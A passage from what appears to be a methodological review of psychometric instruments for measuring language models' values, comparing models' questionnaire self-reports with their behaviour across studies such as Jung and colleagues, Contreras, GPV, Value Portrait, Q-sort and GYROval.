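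| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of the dilemmas for each foundation in which the advice supports it |

The researchers first measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that should make no difference. Averaging their figures over the 17 models gives these results:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rephrased | 57% | 62% | 63% |
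| Answer options in reverse order | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Final colon replaced by a question mark | 92% | 89% | 88% |

People also change some of their answers when researchers rephrase the items. Most models did so about as often as a comparison group of 144 Americans, so Jung and colleagues consider this acceptable. They regard the effect of reversing the options as more serious, because it barely changes people's answers. When the options were reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism. Some of the changes are due to chance, since the models ran at their default temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% of its answers about racism when the options were reversed, but 64% when only the punctuation changed.

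Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated at 0.47 with racism, the authority foundation at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, and fairness at −0.37 with hostile sexism. All three correlations have the predicted sign, but none reaches the magnitude of about 0.48 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 17 models.

Questionnaire scores did not correlate with behaviour as predicted. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score on the questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model. For the five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. These correlations exclude one model that could not follow the task instructions.

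Jung and colleagues acknowledge that relying on composite scores is not ideal. A total sexism score, for example, combines benevolent and hostile sexism, which could plausibly affect a letter differently. Benevolent sexism might produce praise for a woman's warmth, while hostile sexism might produce fainter praise overall.

### How tests can agree with one another and miss behaviour

Two questionnaires can correlate because the same habit affects both, even if that habit affects nothing else. Suppose 47% of the variance in each prejudice score comes from how firmly a model rejects statements that sound offensive, and nothing else links the scores. They will then correlate at 0.47. If this firmness does not affect which adjectives the model puts in a reference letter, neither score will predict the letters. Jung and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which a blunt statement such as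 "Women are too easily offended" can trigger the caution that developers train into their models, while a request for a reference letter may not.

This explains a correlation of zero but not a negative one. Model size is a plausible cause of the negative correlation for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire but to show a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and black users. In the Gemma 3 family, this gap was 0.01 for the smallest model and 2.37 for the largest, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it grew from 0.86 to 3.21. A very small model may contain too little information about San Antonio to steer users to different neighbourhoods by race, and may also be worse at identifying the acceptable answer to a questionnaire.

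The tasks may also match the questionnaires poorly. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that an attitude predicts behaviour well only when both concern the same kind of action and the same target. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the items for purity, or sanctity, mention chastity, disgusting acts and God's approval. One of the purity dilemmas, however, concerns whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower. A model could value chastity highly and still advise tact with the friend.

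The scoring of the letters has a more basic flaw. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her". English uses "her" where it would use either "him" or "his" for a man, so a letter about a woman contains more of these words even if it is otherwise identical. Take a letter of 300 words about Joseph with six uses of "his", three of "him" and six other communal words. That makes nine communal words, and the same letter about Kelly has 15. The odds ratio for the category is then

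$$\frac{15/285}{9/291} = 1.70$$

where 1 would mean no difference. Averaged with four categories that show no difference, it gives a sexism score of 1.14 for a pair of letters without any stereotypes. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns could account for part of every score, and differences in how often models use pronouns could affect their ranking.

Random noise is a weaker objection, because the spread of each model's scores over five runs implies a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the sexism and morality tasks and 0.99 for the housing task. These figures reflect random variation in sampling, but every run used the same tasks, so they don't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of tasks.

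### A questionnaire written for models

All three questionnaires use concepts from human psychology, which may not describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the gap between self-reports and behavior disappears when the items describe things chatbots do. Contreras wrote 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four possible replies each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times.

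Factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five dimensions, for which Contreras kept 100 statements:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness, or giving original and opinionated answers
- verbosity, or adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

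Most of these are styles of behaviour rather than values in Schwartz's sense, but they allow a cleaner test because a model's self-reports and its behaviour can be about the same thing.

To check whether the factors would replicate, he ran the analysis separately on the first and last 15 runs and compared the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \lambda_i'}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \sum_i \lambda_i'^2}}$$

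Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two analyses. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, and researchers usually treat factors as equivalent if it is 0.95 or more. All five factors had coefficients of at least 0.957, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.930 and 0.974. Both halves came from the same 25 models, however, so the factors are stable across runs but might not appear in other models. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.61. A confirmatory model also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.646.

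To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 everyday requests, four per dimension, that invited the relevant behaviour without demanding it. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five dimensions. Each of three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated every reply except those from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

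| Dimension | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well, so the models differ in ways that observers notice. The models' self-descriptions had little to do with those differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

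An earlier version of the analysis showed a positive correlation for guardedness, but Contreras had not reversed the items with negative loadings. The correlation disappeared when he corrected the scores.

Raters alone do not explain the gap, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies and at 0.35 with the number of offers to continue. The two kinds of self-report, statements and scenarios, also gave unrelated scores on matching topics, with a mean correlation of −0.07. Format may therefore explain part of the gap, as it does for stated and revealed preferences.

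### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the ratings lowers any correlation with them, so a low figure could mean that the self-reports are wrong or that the ratings are poor. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The denominator is the highest correlation we can expect given the noise in both measures. Noise limited the expected correlation in the same way for Nair and Wang's short and long answers.

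Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and correlating the halves across models. Half the ratings are less reliable than the full set, so he adjusted this correlation $h$ upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula, $2h/(1+h)$. He measured the reliability of the self-reports by their stability across runs, which was at least 0.965.

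| Dimension | Reliability of human ratings | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, and a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at about 0.78.

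The correction makes a large difference for verbosity. The highest expected correlation is about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is 71% of that. Verbosity was also the only dimension with a clearly positive relation when Contreras analysed the 20 requests separately, with a mean correlation of 0.22. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 is −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction widens it in the same proportion, to about −0.3 to 1.3. Because this range is so wide, extending even past the maximum possible correlation of 1, it gives little information about how good the self-reports are. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

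### Why model judges can flatter self-reports

On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that models describe their own helpfulness fairly well.

One possible reason is that developers train both the judges and the models they rate towards similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model might describe itself in those terms, and a judge might reward replies that fit them, whether or not people find them helpful. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the link, since the correlation between self-reports and judges was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for all three. Length does strongly affect the judges' ratings of verbosity, which correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

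If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, but with 25 models the gap could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but it would not have been if Contreras had corrected for testing five dimensions.

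Part of that difference arises because the judges rated 100 replies from each model, while people rated between 7 and 19, so the judges' averages contain less noise. Correcting for the reliability of the human ratings raises 0.18 to 0.26, which closes about a quarter of the gap. A fairer comparison would use the judges' ratings of only the 300 replies that people also rated. Checking that several judges agree does not rule out a bias they all share, because a shared bias makes them agree more.

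### Comparing a model's claims with its own choices

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values each model states with the actions it chooses. The study combined 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion, into 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that supports the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. For example, one action that supports social power is choosing a health care provider for one's family and making sure everyone complies.

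The researchers first asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, how much they agreed with each value in each setting. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one of which expressed the value. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt for each task. For health in Nigeria, for instance, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

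Shen and colleagues reduce every response to "agree" or "disagree" and report the match as an F1 score, a statistic from machine learning. In its usual form, F1 counts matches on only one of the two answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + m}$$

where $a$ is the number of matches on that answer and $m$ is the number of mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall score, 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, 0.179. A reader might take 0.564 to mean that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself almost half the time. In fact its stated value and chosen action differed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. If the researchers counted matches on "disagree", which they coded as 1, the formula implies about 740 of them. The other 5,500 or so cases, in which the model agreed with a value and also acted on it, would not raise the score.

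The share of mismatches has the opposite weakness, because a model that endorses nearly every value and picks nearly every supporting action will have few mismatches even if its actions never match its rare disagreements. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. The models may act less consistently in settings they know less about, but F1 also changes with how often a model disagrees with a value.

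*Knowing But Not Doing* uses situations closer to what users ask about. Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write actions that express Schwartz's ten values. They used these to build VALACT-15K, a dataset of 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different values. Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers also gave 55 Americans the questionnaire and a sample of about 110 questions each, and kept the 47 participants who passed the attention checks.

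The researchers compared the importance of the ten values in the questionnaire with how often respondents chose each value. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Because each figure is based on ten values, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.4 to 0.8 for models and −0.3 to 0.8 for people. These intervals are too wide to establish whether models are less consistent than people, or how consistent either group is.

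The mismatch in models is unlikely to come from an inability to recognize which option expresses a value. When asked to pick the option that best expressed a named value, four models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly when they had to answer as a person who held the value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement.

### Does reasoning narrow the gap?

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 requests for advice to test whether a model acts on its values more often when it thinks about them before answering. The model first marked each of Schwartz's ten values as something to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising the user. It then wrote advice twice, once immediately and once after four written steps of reasoning. Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, identified the values in the text.

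The alignment rate here is a macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". The table shows the results for 500 of the requests.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

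Reasoning widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in Gemini 3 Flash. All four changes were statistically significant but small. For GPT-4o, the average distance between stated values and advice across all requests rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785. A difference of 0.05 means that one of the ten values is off by one step, for example "neutral" instead of "encourage", so reasoning added about one step for every five requests. The same figures imply that at least 64% of the values matched exactly both with and without reasoning, which is hard to see from the alignment rates.

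Rakshit and colleagues call the result pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that appears principled but does not align actions with values. To find out where values get lost, they calculated how often a value that GPT-4o mentioned in its reasoning also appeared in its advice. Security and universalism often did, while stimulation, power and achievement often disappeared. The researchers suggest that training towards socially acceptable answers may filter out self-interested values. Dropping a value isn't necessarily a failure, though, because an adviser can properly consider a client's status and decide that it doesn't matter. A short reply also cannot express every value the model marked as worth encouraging.

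The experiment provides little evidence about models trained to reason at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B just followed an instruction to write out four steps, and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models tested, was the only one that improved.

The researchers then tried to close the gap with a system that compares a draft with a target set of values and rewrites the draft. Rewriting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. However, the same automated scorer both finds the errors and measures alignment, so some of the gain may come from fitting the advice to the scorer.

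### What is left to predict when models choose alike?

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the choice profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, regardless of whether their developers were American or Chinese. If models make the same choices, a questionnaire cannot predict differences in what they choose, however accurate it is.

Models' value profiles can still differ when they correlate at 0.99. If each profile consists of a common profile plus the model's own deviations, the deviations account for 1% of the variance. If the rates at which models chose the ten values had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a typical deviation would be 0.8 points. Researchers can measure a difference that small with 15,000 questions, but few users would notice it.

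The agreement may also reflect the options more than the models' values. The average choices of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with those of the models, which suggests that some options were better advice. For example, someone with a troubled marriage rarely needs an action written to express power. Individual people varied much more, with correlations between −0.79 and 0.98, but some of that variation is noise, because each person answered about a hundredth as many questions as most of the models, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

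Models differ more when they write their own replies or choose from a longer list. Contreras's raters and judges agreed on differences in guardedness between models, and the housing gaps in Jung and colleagues' study ranged from almost nothing to 3.21. The questionnaires failed to predict these differences.

### How well do human values predict behaviour?

People's values also predict single acts weakly, because any one act depends on mood, money, opportunity and much else. Averaging many acts cancels some of these influences. If a value correlates at $r_1$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with their average is

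$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With $r_1 = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.10$, the correlation rises from 0.15 for one act to 0.39 for the average of 20. Jung and colleagues averaged dozens of letters or dilemmas per model, and Contreras's judges rated 100 replies from each, so weak prediction of single acts cannot explain the results for models.

Jung and colleagues and Contreras both ask whether respondents with higher scores behave differently from respondents with lower ones. The figure of 0.41 for people in *Knowing But Not Doing* compares ten values within a group, so it is not the right standard for these two studies. A closer human comparison is the correlation of 0.40 between beneficence scores and hypothetical charitable giving in Kahane and colleagues' study. That correlation is for a single decision closely matched to the subscale, so it is a favourable case rather than a typical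 one.

Contreras's average of 0.09 is well below the 0.40 between beneficence and giving, and its confidence interval ends at 0.18. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the average only to 0.15. The evidence is less decisive for individual dimensions. The intervals for responsiveness, boldness and verbosity all include 0.40, so a relation that strong remains possible for each of them. The intervals for deference and guardedness end below it, at 0.23 and 0.16.

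## Which instruments have been designed for models?

Most of the questionnaires covered so far ask a model to describe itself, and the scores have predicted models' behavior poorly, so some researchers have designed new instruments for models. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which scores text that the model writes freely. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has the model rate replies to realistic requests. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has it rank moral statements, and Didenko and colleagues have it choose between two courses of action. ValueLex and *Values in the Wild* derive the value dimensions themselves from words that models produce.

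| Instrument | Source of the dimensions | The model's task | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPV | Any theory of values the researcher chooses | Answer open questions | Response bias in ratings |
| Value Portrait | Schwartz's ten values | Rate replies to realistic requests | Items whose labels reflect annotators' guesses |
| Q-sort | Differences in how 35 people sorted statements | Rank 140 statements | Agreement with everything |
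| GYROval | Two axes from cross-national surveys | Choose between two actions | Rankings that change with role, topic or language |
| ValueLex | Value words that models generate | Name values | Human concepts that may not fit models |
| Values in the Wild | Values found in real conversations | Its ordinary work | Artificial test situations |

### Scoring free text

GPV begins with open questions that a language model wrote to bring out values. The model under test answers them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the answers into short statements, each of which should express one attitude and make sense on its own. The researchers first tried the method on human writing. In their example, a child's diary entry about lost money becomes "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer."

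A second model, ValueLlama, then compares every statement with every value. Ye and colleagues made it by training Llama 3 8B on questionnaire items and other labelled statements. ValueLlama judges whether statement $s$ is relevant to value $v$, and estimates the probabilities that it supports the value, opposes it or does neither. If the statement is relevant and takes a side, its score is

$$w_{vs} = P(\text{support} \mid v, s) - P(\text{oppose} \mid v, s)$$

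The model's score for a value is the average score of the statements, excluding any that are irrelevant or neutral. Suppose a statement about winning a prize has a 90% chance of supporting achievement and a 5% chance of opposing it, while one about turning down a promotion has chances of 20% and 70%. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives scores of 0.85 and −0.50, which average 0.175.

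This average ignores how often a value comes up. A model that praises achievement once gets about the same score as one that praises it in every answer, although the second seems to give it more weight. GPV is therefore better at measuring whether a model supports or opposes a value than how important the value is to the model.

In a test on 200 questionnaire items, ValueLlama was right about relevance 90.0% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%. Since 146 of the items support their values, a model that always answered "support" would have been right 73% of the time. Questionnaire items are tidier than statements extracted from conversation, so accuracy may be lower in actual use.

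The researchers scored 17 models with GPV, with self-report questionnaires and with ValueBench, an earlier benchmark built from questionnaire items. With the two older tools, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively with one another across the models, a pattern that response bias would produce. Subtracting each model's average did not reveal the expected structure. With GPV, the expected structure appeared, as neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively. GPV also gave more consistent scores for similar values from different theories, such as individualism and self-direction. Across four such pairs, the average correlation was 0.57 with GPV, 0.21 with self-reports and −0.01 with ValueBench.

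ValueLlama could have produced much of this structure by itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that it has learned how values correlate and uses this to score coherently. They count this as a strength, but it makes the evidence partly circular. If ValueLlama scores every statement about independence as support for both individualism and self-direction, the two scores will rise together whoever wrote the text. A comparison with a different scorer, a dictionary that counts value-related words, gave much weaker results. On 791 human blogs, its scores correlated with GPV's at only 0.04 to 0.09 for the same broad group of values. The dictionary's method may explain this, since it counts any mention of money as a sign that the writer values power.

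The researchers tested whether value scores could predict the 17 models' results on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. They trained a simple classifier to judge from the value scores which models were safer. It was right 85.6% of the time with GPV scores, 67.8% with ValueBench and 56.7% with self-reports, using whichever theory of values worked best for each tool. But GPV's 100 prompts for this test also came from SALAD-Bench's data. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon gets a better safety score, and similar refusals provide the statements about avoiding harm that GPV scores. GPV therefore had an advantage over the questionnaires, because its scores and the safety scores came from responses to the same kind of request. The result doesn't establish that GPV could predict behaviour in other settings, such as the reference letters that Jung and colleagues studied.

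### Labels from the people who hold the values

Most value benchmarks depend on someone's judgement about which value a text expresses. Han and colleagues checked such labels in samples from two datasets. They asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then correlated these ratings with the same people's scores on a values questionnaire. Only 5% of the texts from one dataset and 10% from the other matched their original labels. A text that an annotator labels as expressing security may not appeal especially to people who value security.

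Value Portrait labels responses by correlating people's ratings of them with those people's own value scores. The researchers selected 104 queries from conversations with chatbots, Reddit posts about personal conflicts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each, giving 520 query-response pairs. An average of 46 people, from a pool of 681, rated each response from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The raters then completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. A response became an item for a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' scores for that value. The researchers had first told GPT-4o which value to express, but only 11.25% of those responses correlated with the intended value.

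Some of the links between responses and values are probably accidental. The researchers examined 5,200 combinations of response and value and found 549 significant correlations stronger than 0.30 in either direction. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated combinations would pass that threshold by chance, so up to 220 of the links, or two-fifths, could be false. The test would also miss a true correlation of exactly 0.30 about half the time. Repeating the ratings with new people would help to identify the real links, as Kahane and colleagues did when they checked their two factors on a new sample.

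Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate the selected responses, using three prompt wordings and both orders of the options. They subtracted each model's average rating from its value scores, as Schwartz does. Most models scored high for benevolence, security and self-direction, and low for power, achievement and tradition. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.76 and 0.96, but the scoring rule as written keeps only positive correlations, so response bias could have inflated these figures. The responses with negative correlations could serve as reverse-keyed items. They have the advantage of expressing a different view instead of adding "not" to the same one.

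One experiment raises doubts about whether the human labels fit models. When the researchers told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o does not understand benevolence deeply. But the items may be at fault, since a model trying to be benevolent may not choose the responses that appeal to benevolent people. Even when a person and a model both agree with advice to see a lawyer, the person may agree because she values security, and the model because its developers trained it to recommend professionals.

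Value Portrait needs no scoring model because the researchers average the ratings. But GPT-4o wrote all the responses, which could favour GPT-4o and related models. Chetvergov and colleagues, who took some of their situations from Value Portrait, found that models strongly preferred their own advice. The evidence for validity comes from people's ratings and questionnaire scores. To test the scores against behaviour, researchers would have to check, for example, whether models with high security scores also give more cautious advice.

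### Forced sorting

Zheng and colleagues use a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size, so they cannot differ in overall agreement. Suppose respondents must sort five statements into five columns, numbered −2 to +2, with one statement in each. The table shows how two invented models would rate the statements from 0 to 10, and where both would place them.

| Statement | Model A's rating | Model B's rating | Column for both |
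|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your promises | 10 | 5 | +2 |
| Help your neighbours | 9 | 4 | +1 |
| Respect your elders | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Win competitions | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| Become rich | 6 | 1 | −2 |

Model A rates every statement five points higher than model B does, but their sorts are identical. Like other ipsative scores, the sorts can't show whether model A holds all five values more strongly or just tends to agree with statements. A low column doesn't imply rejection either, since model A has to put becoming rich last despite rating it mildly positively. Every sort has the same average and spread, so sorts can differ only in shape, one of Cronbach and Gleser's three parts of a profile.

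The study used 140 statements based mainly on Schwartz's refined theory of 19 values. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements on a screen into nine columns, which ran from −4 to +4 and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Each of 12 models instead ranked all 140, and a program put the first eight statements in the top column, the next 12 in the second, and so on. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 240 sorts.

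Ordinary factor analysis groups items that respondents answer similarly. Zheng and colleagues instead used it to group people who sorted the statements similarly, and found three viewpoints: empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5). Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints. The researchers then gave each statement three coordinates, its positions in the three viewpoints. For each model, they gave the statements another three coordinates, based on the three main patterns of variation between the model's ten runs. They rotated the model's coordinates to fit the human ones as closely as possible and correlated the two sets, with results ranging from 0.04 to 0.37.

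These figures are hard to interpret because, as in Peereboom and colleagues' study, the human results describe differences between people, while the model's describe differences between runs of one model. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the sorts varied too little for the calculation. Among the rest, models that were less consistent between runs scored as more similar to people, with a correlation of −0.82 between the published consistency and similarity figures at each temperature. GPT-5.1 was the least consistent, with an average correlation of less than 0.5 between runs, and the most similar to people. The similarity score may therefore depend more on random variation than on the model's priorities.

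A simpler analysis compares each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it matches best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, which suggests that models and people have quite different priorities. But the sorts also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-5.1's average sorts under different paraphrases of the prompt correlated with one another at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Ranking 140 statements in one response is demanding, and even perfectly consistent sorts might not reflect a model's priorities, because the model could produce them by copying the order in which the prompt lists the statements.

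A fixed rule turns rankings into scores, so no scoring model can add bias. The human viewpoints come from 35 people and one set of English statements, and Zheng and colleagues do not present them as a standard for models in general. They leave to future work the question of whether differences in sorting predict differences in behaviour.

### A grid of scenarios

GYROval is designed to test whether a ranking of models holds when circumstances change. Didenko and colleagues use two axes from research by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who compare cultures. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to emancipation, which includes autonomy, equality and having a voice. Each axis has four facets. The researchers combined the eight facets with seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles to make $8 \times 7 \times 4 = 224$ scenarios.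 In these roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Every scenario offers two defensible actions, and the score is the share of choices that are secular or emancipative.

Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a higher temperature. For each axis, the researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and calculated Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings. With $m$ rankings, the average correlation between any two of them is

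$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The scenarios differ between roles and themes, so even perfectly stable models would not produce identical rankings. The researchers shuffled scenarios between conditions to estimate the correlation such models would show.

| What varies | Emancipation | Expected if stable | Secularity | Expected if stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
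| Language | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The model's role had the largest effect on its choices. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 80% when models judged other people and 57% when they acted as agents. The size of this effect differed greatly between models. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipation score varied by 7 percentage points between roles, and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46. A company that plans to use a model as an agent should therefore not rely on scores from scenarios in which it only gives advice. The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom, while some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

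GYROval does not control for position bias. The two options always appeared in the same order, and an automated check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios. It came second in 129 of them, so a model that always chose the second option would score 91% on these scenarios. A bias towards the second option could also make the rankings look stable, because it might be the same in every role, theme and language. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its details. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

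The fixed order also makes their evidence from inside the models harder to interpret. In four open-weight models, the researchers calculated how average internal activity differed between the two kinds of choice. Adding this difference to a model's computation reversed between 50% and 100% of its choices. They interpret this as evidence that GYROval measures something represented inside the models. But if the emancipative option is nearly always option 2, the added difference may represent "option 2" as much as emancipation. The researchers set aside 40 control scenarios but did not use them to check whether the effect was specific to values.

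No model scores the choices, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and was also one of the 20 models tested. The human labels are contested even when applied to people. Sokolov found that the survey index behind the emancipation axis does not measure the same thing in every country. Didenko and colleagues did not give the scenarios to people or collect any outside measure of the models' behaviour. They mention a donation task that could serve as such a measure, in which Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour.

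### Dimensions from models' own words

These four instruments all start from values or viewpoints found in people. Contreras took the factors of his model-specific questionnaire from models' answers, but he wrote the statements himself. ValueLex, which Biedma, Yi and colleagues presented in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), starts from words that models generate. It relies on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people develop words for the personal differences that matter to them. The same hypothesis led psychologists to the Big Five. Biedma and colleagues asked more than 30 models for words describing their values, then used factor analysis and grouping by meaning to reduce the words to three dimensions: competence, character and integrity.

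Those models are now obsolete, and the lexical hypothesis may not carry over to models. People developed words for character over many generations because they needed to describe one another. Models learned these words from human text, and their developers then trained them to act as capable and honest assistants. A model that names competence and integrity may be describing the role it was trained for, so the three dimensions may not be the ones on which models' behaviour differs.

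*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, used a Claude model to identify the values expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. It found 3,307 values. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts, while others were more specialised, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice. Anthropic was studying its own models, and newer versions have since replaced them.

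The 3,307 values are labels, not dimensions of the kind that factor analysis finds. Two labels may be near synonyms, and grouping them by meaning does not show that the values rise and fall together. How often a model expresses each value also depends on what users ask. A model that mostly helps with programming will express different values from one that mostly gives relationship advice, even if both would respond identically to the same request.

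Using Claude to label Claude's replies is another possible source of bias, because the labelling model and the replying model may share assumptions about which replies count as, for example, respectful. Checking the labels with human readers or another company's model would help, but outsiders cannot repeat the study without Anthropic's conversations. They could apply the method to public collections of chatbot conversations, such as those from which Han and colleagues drew some of their queries. Because the study finds values in the model's actual replies, researchers don't need separate evidence that these values appear in practice. They could still test whether the values found in one set of conversations predict the model's behaviour in new conversations on other subjects.
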